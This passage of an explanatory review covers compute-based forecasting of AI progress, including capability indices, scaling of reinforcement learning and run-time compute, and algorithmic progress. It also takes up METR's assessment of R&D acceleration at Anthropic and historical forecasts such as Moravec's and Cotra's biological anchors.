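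A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores.

None of this uses any information about compute, so the relationship between the two is a real finding. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

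C = k × ln(F) + b

Better methods raise b, and methods improved alongside compute, so Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models that shared a training recipe. They could do this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39, to a model's capability. On the same scale, GPT-5 is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a gap of 20 points on ECI, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. The lowest and highest values of k give 7 and 11 points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index.

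The leading ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If k is 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that rise would require effective compute to grow about 33× a year, three times the 10× that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The required growth depends heavily on k. It would be 19× if k were 11 points and more than 100× if k were 7. The evidence on k comes from only twelve models, all from one company and none of them a reasoning model.

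A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a leading coding benchmark than their overall scores suggest, and worse on a benchmark that includes images. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning and cover only some economically useful work. ECI therefore predicts how models will do on the next set of tests better than it predicts how useful they will be in a particular job.

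### Bounded and unbounded measures

The same growth in compute can look like saturation, steady progress or explosive progress, depending on how capability is measured. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from their capability scale, ECI, to METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the tenfold increase in compute that adds 9 ECI points multiplies the time horizon by about four. The same increase would be barely visible on a benchmark where the model already scores 98%.

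Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose compute grows very fast, because it keeps spending more, with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from better chips and algorithms. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on it eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if the gap persists. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. An unbounded measure that grows in a regular way is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

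The earlier table shows how the choice of measure can determine whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose one developer always has 8,100 times as much compute as another. At the start, they succeed on 82% and 45% of the short answers, a gap of 37 points. After both increase their compute 8,100-fold, the gap is 13 points. But the longest answer each can complete half the time has gone from 35 and 9 tokens to 139 and 35, so the gap on that measure has grown fourfold.

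Chess programs' ratings, for example, rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and in principle the programs can keep improving against one another over many orders of magnitude of compute. They surpassed people long ago, and even a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. An unbounded measure such as ratings is therefore needed to forecast which program will win a tournament, but a bounded one, such as win rate against people, is needed to judge whether computers can beat humans.

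The theorems concern the very long run. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap on a meek measure widens before it narrows, possibly for so long that a policymaker would see only the widening. Some rewards also depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one.

Forecasters who choose an unbounded measure must also decide how it will grow. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that people "strongly disagree" about the extent to which time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. The update adds two other measures for estimating the compute that an automated coder would need, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. All three measures gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although they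 share the same compute projections.

### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

All the scaling laws above assume that developers spend their compute on pre-training. Since 2024 they have put much of the growth in compute into two other uses. One is reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind reasoning training, which strengthens whatever in the model produced correct answers to practice problems. The other is run-time compute, or inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models use far more of it than earlier models did.

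The shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning (RL) was abrupt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely to a million-fold increase in pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used ten times more again, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. RL compute started from a tiny base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training on R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

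In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate the returns to each use of compute. On a test of competition mathematics, 100 times as much run-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 was consistent with this, with 10,000 times as much RL raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord then put run-time compute, RL and pre-training on one scale, using earlier studies which found that 1,000 times as much run-time compute is worth about 100 times as much pre-training.

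| Use of compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on the mathematics test | Increase needed to match 100× more pre-training | When developers pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | 100× | 1,000× | every time someone uses the model |
| RL | 10,000× | 1,000,000× | once per model |

These estimates explain why total training compute was a poor guide to progress in 2024 and 2025. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute brings a large gain in ability but increases the total by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain but multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that scaling RL with little added total compute could bring perhaps one or two more jumps, and that a million-fold increase in RL compute from Grok 4's level was not feasible.

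The main criticism in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, is that there is little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its original chart, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Developers also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny share of the total, so the early curves probably understate what better methods can do. Epoch AI accepts that run-time compute is often the cheaper way to raise a score but disputes that the cost stays high. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year.

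Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of RL scaling, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on single chips. They found that results follow an S-curve with a ceiling:

gain in success rate = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, M is the amount that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, going from M to ten times M raises the gain from 50% to 91% of the maximum, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and correctly predicted its success rate at 100,000. This tested the curve over only a doubling of compute, but forecasters extrapolate over factors of hundreds or thousands.

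Using higher numerical precision in one part of the model also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%, without more compute. Some methods that looked best with little compute did worse with more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn more from each unit of RL compute, although a model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of one with 72 billion early in training. The return on RL therefore depends on the amount of pre-training, and a forecaster cannot simply add the gains from the two.

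Even counting the compute has become harder. RL uses chips less fully than pre-training does, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in pre-training and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. Models with the same training total can therefore differ in cost as well as ability, and the total leaves out run-time compute.

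Ord still expects companies to scale pre-training, RL and run time. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he suggested that the best split between them might be about 3:1:2, and guessed that scaling's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The index shows no slowdown so far. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, about what you would get by adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's 150. This is weak evidence against him, because scores on a test that ignores cost will keep rising while developers spend more on each answer. He also pointed out that RL works best where a computer can check the result and developers care enough to train on it, so benchmark scores have become less representative of what models can do elsewhere.

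## Progress that does not come from more compute

AI also improves because researchers find better training methods, and AI systems now help with a growing share of that research. A forecaster can leave these other sources of progress out of a compute projection if they contribute little, improve at a steady rate, or improve only as fast as compute grows. The evidence shows that their contribution is not small, but it is harder to tell whether they improve steadily or only as fast as compute.

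### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it as methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI that helps to build better AI, gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

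Other estimates of the rate vary widely. For pre-training alone, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated 3× a year in 2024, while Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the rate depends on the size of the model, at 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× for the largest. For the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows pre-training, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated about 3.5× in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), and Ho estimated 10× in 2026. The newer estimate of about 6× that Genewein and colleagues cite lies between these two.

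| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | pre-training | 1.5× | 8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | pre-training | 2.5× | 98× |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training | 3× | 243× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | whole process | 3.5× | 525× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | whole process | 10× | 100,000× |

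Algorithms account for a large part of progress under all the estimates for large models. If training compute grows 5× a year, algorithmic gains of 2.5× a year account for 36% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and gains of 10× a year account for 59%.

Much of the spread comes from poor data. Developers of the leading closed models have published little about training compute since 2024, and any error in a model's estimated compute becomes an equal error in its algorithmic gain. ECI can be used as a rough cross-check. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9.2 points, an estimate based on the Llama models, then the recent rise of 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow about 33× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 6.6×. But the number of points per tenfold increase is uncertain,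 so the algorithmic share could be anywhere from about 4× to more than 20×.

The difference that Gundlach and colleagues found between small and large models also casts doubt on multiplying physical compute by a single algorithmic factor, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods save compute mainly in very large runs, part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress would not have happened without more compute. A developer whose training runs stopped growing could then expect smaller algorithmic gains.

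### The argument that algorithms follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress depends much more heavily on compute, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If they are right, a forecaster who projects compute has already projected algorithmic progress.

Their model starts with the 50% time horizon, Y, which depends on training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A:

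Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. A second equation, which economists use for the growth of ideas in general, describes how quickly the multiplier improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, the compute that developers spend on trying out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

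growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose that A improves so fast that A^β outpaces E^λ. The right-hand side then falls and progress slows. If A improves too slowly, the right-hand side rises and progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it does now, half of any gap from this settled rate closes within months. If experimental and training compute also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the time horizon grows at a rate

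growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant as well. The model therefore implies that if growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

In this model, a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress, which makes the total slowdown much worse. For example, growth of 5× a year in compute and 3.5× in algorithms combines to 17.5×. If compute growth halves on a log scale, to 2.2× a year, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute still expects 7.8× a year in total. In the model, algorithmic growth halves as well, and the total drops to 4.2×. After five years, the two projections of effective compute differ by a factor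 of 23.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share nearly the same methods, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla scaling law raised the share explained to 94.9%.

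This supports only half of the argument. The fit shows that more compute lengthens time horizons at a steady rate when methods are held constant, so it can't show that methods improve only as fast as compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive even for the first half, since it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. In the model, the date is 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the improvement needed to reach it comes after the slowdown.

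Whitfill and colleagues state that their model assumes there is no self-reinforcing surge in software progress. Compute is the only limit on research in their equation for new ideas, so AI systems that do the work of thousands of researchers would not speed up progress in the model. The model's result still holds if human researchers are added to the equation, as long as their number grows in step with compute. It no longer holds once AI can supply research labor much faster than companies add chips.

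### The acceleration of 2024

The model also depends on time horizons and compute both growing at constant rates, but only compute has. Capabilities began improving faster in 2024 without a matching change in the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

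Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change of trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each record, then measured how well each curve predicted the following six months. Three of the four measures had accelerated: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

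The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

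Compute played a part in the change, since reasoning models use more of it for reinforcement learning and at run time, but Epoch AI cannot separate its effect from that of other changes that happened at the same time. The change barely showed in total training compute, so a forecaster watching that total in early 2024 could not have told that progress was about to speed up.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

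Stronger evidence of a second acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on training compute, staffing, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends so heavily on compute and other inputs have diminishing returns.

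METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, to compare progress before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration.

This contradicts outsiders' plausible explanation for the strength of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that Anthropic had simply trained a model about five times larger. A one-off jump in size would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. Outsiders could not check this explanation, but METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute.

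METR attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR judged that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The effect estimated from code output is smaller. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR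 researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's total output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

The estimated acceleration also depends on choices in the analysis. Reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

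Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

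The report led some forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. It matters for compute-based forecasts mainly because a leading developer appears to have progressed faster while its training compute stayed on trend.

### Could experimental compute explain it?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its finding does not cover experimental compute, which drives algorithmic progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. METR did say it saw no sign that a shortage of experimental compute would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but this does not show whether Anthropic had recently increased its experimental compute faster than before.

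The equations show how fast experimental compute would have to grow. If training and experimental compute both normally grow 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, and algorithms improve 3.5× a year, or 0.54, then effective compute grows by 1.24 orders of magnitude a year, and λ ÷ β is 0.54 ÷ 0.70, or 0.78. ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so making it rise 1.9 times as fast takes 1.9 × 1.24, or 2.36 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute supplies 0.70 of that, leaving 1.66 for algorithms. Experimental compute would therefore have to grow by 1.66 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.1 orders of magnitude a year, roughly 140×.

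Even a speed-up of 1.4 would require experimental compute to grow about 22× a year, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute grows about 4× a year. Shifting chips toward experiments could therefore explain part of the acceleration, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless experiments improve algorithms far more than the model assumes.

AI assistants need compute too, so their work and growth in compute are not fully separate explanations for faster research. Companies may be speeding up research by running assistants on chips they previously used for something else. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been above 1% at the start, and it can't grow 100-fold again. If Anthropic made a similar shift,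 some of its acceleration may come from a one-time move of chips into AI assistance, and progress could slow once the move is complete.

### Why the public trend still looks straight

Epoch AI's record of public models shows no second acceleration. On the day METR published its report, Epoch AI still described the best ECI score on its dashboard as rising in a straight line, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was almost exactly on that line. If progress at the public frontier had sped up by a factor of 1.4 in October 2025, the score would have been about 170, or about 177 with a factor of 1.9.

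The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different models. METR included three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026 but not released, so no outside index could include them. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest models, put the speed-up at 1.7. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence from public models alone supports a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's line also follows the best model from any developer, so one company can speed up while the frontier does not, particularly if that company started behind and is catching up.

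The baselines differ as well. METR compared recent growth with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes six months before reasoning models. If the frontier rose at 6 points a year in those months and 14 afterwards, it averaged about 11.5 over the whole period. Steady progress of 14 points a year would then look like a 1.2-fold speed-up, although the rate had not changed since September 2024. METR warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

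Anthropic's index may also overstate progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on its own index above Epoch AI's independent scores. If the unreleased models are as strong as Anthropic's index indicates, Epoch AI's line should bend upward once they or similar models are released to the public.

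### Does compute limit research done by AI?

AI may now be speeding up AI research, but one argument is that a fixed supply of chips strictly limits how far it can do so. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results if they shared the same chips.

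The opposing argument is that good researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more informative ones, stop hopeless runs early, and write code that uses each chip more efficiently. They can also work on problems that need little compute.

Economists describe the disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. A standard formula for research output R, with labor L and experimental compute E equally important at the start, is

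R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, labor and compute each limit what the other can add, so with compute fixed, more labor can raise research output only up to a ceiling. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows how much research output rises with labor when compute is fixed. The values of σ are illustrative. For σ = 1, the formula becomes √(L × E).

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 2 | Labor × 12 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
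|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.4× | 3.5× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 1.5× | 5.0× | 30× | no limit |

When AI only doubles what researchers can do, all three cases give nearly the same result. Today's speed-up is therefore poor evidence about whether a shortage of compute will eventually stop further gains. The cases differ clearly only after AI has multiplied research labor many times over, which is when forecasters most want to know the answer.

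Historical data have not settled how easily AI research can substitute labor for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity of substitution, σ, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They point out that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, the compute required for useful research rises as frontier models grow, and today's stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments each year. The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

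The most direct evidence that AI can use compute more efficiently comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of "research taste," the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended tasks are typical of AI research. A model designs the experiments, and the same coding agent always carries them out, so differences in programming skill do not affect the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model that matches the expert score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2.

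The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. If that multiplier held for all of a company's experiments, it would equal about seven months of compute growth at 4× a year. The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

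The same study also gives a reason for caution, because the models' final scores show no acceleration and still double about every 14.6 months. Models now reach the expert level with much less compute, but they are not improving beyond it any faster than before. The tasks are also tiny. An H100 can perform at most about 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP in 40 hours, less than a three-millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Many of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found appear mainly at large scale, where neither a human nor an AI can judge a method without running it.

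Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips. In their rough calculation, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort has eventually raised efficiency by about 1%. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points of ECI. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, though the figure has been rising.

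Their 6.5 points are equivalent to 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The estimate from the Llama models was only 9, which would raise the threshold to about 26%. But AI can speed up progress substantially without reaching either threshold. At 9% per point, the pace of progress in the model would settle at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × 6.5), or about 2.4 times what it would be without AI's help. With the lower Llama figure, it would settle at about 1.5 times. Both fall within the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic, so even a doubling of the pace would not prove that progress has become self-sustaining.

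Some economists expect the feedback from automating AI research to become strong enough to cause explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as automation spreads quickly enough from task to task.

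Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a surge could stop early. AI helps most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Suppose building a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's coauthors, does not consider the evidence for any such obstacle overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

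## How forecasts built on compute have turned out

Forecasters have used compute since at least 1988 to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check. Each forecast combines a projection of available compute with an estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs. The hardware projections have mostly been close. The larger errors were in estimating the pace of algorithmic progress and the compute required.

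### Matching the speed of the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would run as fast as the human brain. Moravec estimated the brain's speed from experience with machine vision. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he wrote that a computer performing 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line in live video, and that 100 MIPS was enough to follow something as irregular as a road. Matching the edge and motion detection of the human retina would take about 1,000 MIPS. The brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, so in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

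He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. His forecast for human-level AI changed more. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

The hardware forecasts held up well. The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Moravec's 1988 projection of processing power was almost exactly right. Grace (2015) compared then-current prices with Moravec's late-1990s graph and found that a billion calculations per second cost $3, where the graph implied about $1. Prices were falling roughly tenfold every four years, so Moravec was about two years too early. His estimate of the brain's computing power is about 4×10¹³ FLOP/s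 on the conversion Grace used, and a single H100 is more than 20 times as fast.

Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware in 2010. The brain's speed suggests when a computer could run a human-level program, but developers of neural networks must first train the program, which takes far more compute than running it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

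Kurzweil's predicted date is close to many current forecasts, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* counts this in the method's favor. But nobody can check his prediction until the end of the decade, and agreement among forecasters who extend similar trends is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI" by estimating the compute needed to train it. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

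Her main estimate of the compute requirement took three steps:

1. **The brain's speed.** The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells). If each passes on about one signal a second, and a signal is worth about one FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, which gives 10¹⁶. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain.
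2. **The size of the model.** At about 10 FLOP per parameter, a system that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.
3. **The cost of training it.** Scaling laws suggested a requirement of about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H depends on how long the model has to act before it learns whether it did well. Delays of a few minutes, a few hours and a few years gave 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

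Cotra also used estimates independent of this reasoning. One was the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs over the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. Another was the computation performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. A third started from the amount of information in the human genome. She gave each estimate a weight and combined them into a probability distribution.

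The other half of the report projected how much compute a developer could afford:

affordable effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic gain

*Transformative AI and Compute* lists her assumptions. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run, then about $1 million for published models, could rise to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of 10× to 100,000×. Each factor followed an S-curve, so growth would eventually slow.

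Cotra compared the compute needed for transformative AI with the compute someone could afford. This gave a 10% chance that someone could afford enough by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra treated these figures as a rough guide to when the technology would arrive.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%. The main reason for the change was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could then help to automate the rest. She had previously assumed that a transformative system would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. The narrower job needs a smaller model and a shorter delay between action and feedback, so it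 requires less compute.

She also corrected her estimate of compute per dollar in 2020, which was too low by a factor of nearly 10, partly because large companies pay less for chips than the rental prices she had used. Prices had fallen at roughly the rate she expected.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected compute-based forecasting in a 2021 essay. He argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine would need, because engineers will build intelligence by some method that nobody yet understands. Astral Codex Ten summarizes a related argument that AI has already moved from hand-written rules to tree search to deep learning, so extending deep learning's progress for 30 years leaves out the next such change. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra expected.

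*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that averaging several estimates cancels out noise only if the process that produced them is sound. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the evolution estimate, although their computing has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The paper argues that keeping such a number gives readers reason to doubt the report's other estimates.

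Defenders reply that a wide range of compute requirements still limits the possible dates, because compute grows exponentially. The blog Cold Takes adds that the report does not try to pinpoint the most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, and keeping only the brain-based estimate with a delay of hours to days would barely change the result.

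The strength of this reply depends on the growth rate. The table below starts from 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes constant growth instead of Cotra's S-curves. The slower rate comes from the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, as John Crox reports it in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The faster rate is the actual growth in effective compute according to the retrospective, which uses Epoch AI's data.

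| Basis of the requirement | Training compute, FLOP | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10²⁴ | 2023 | 2021 |
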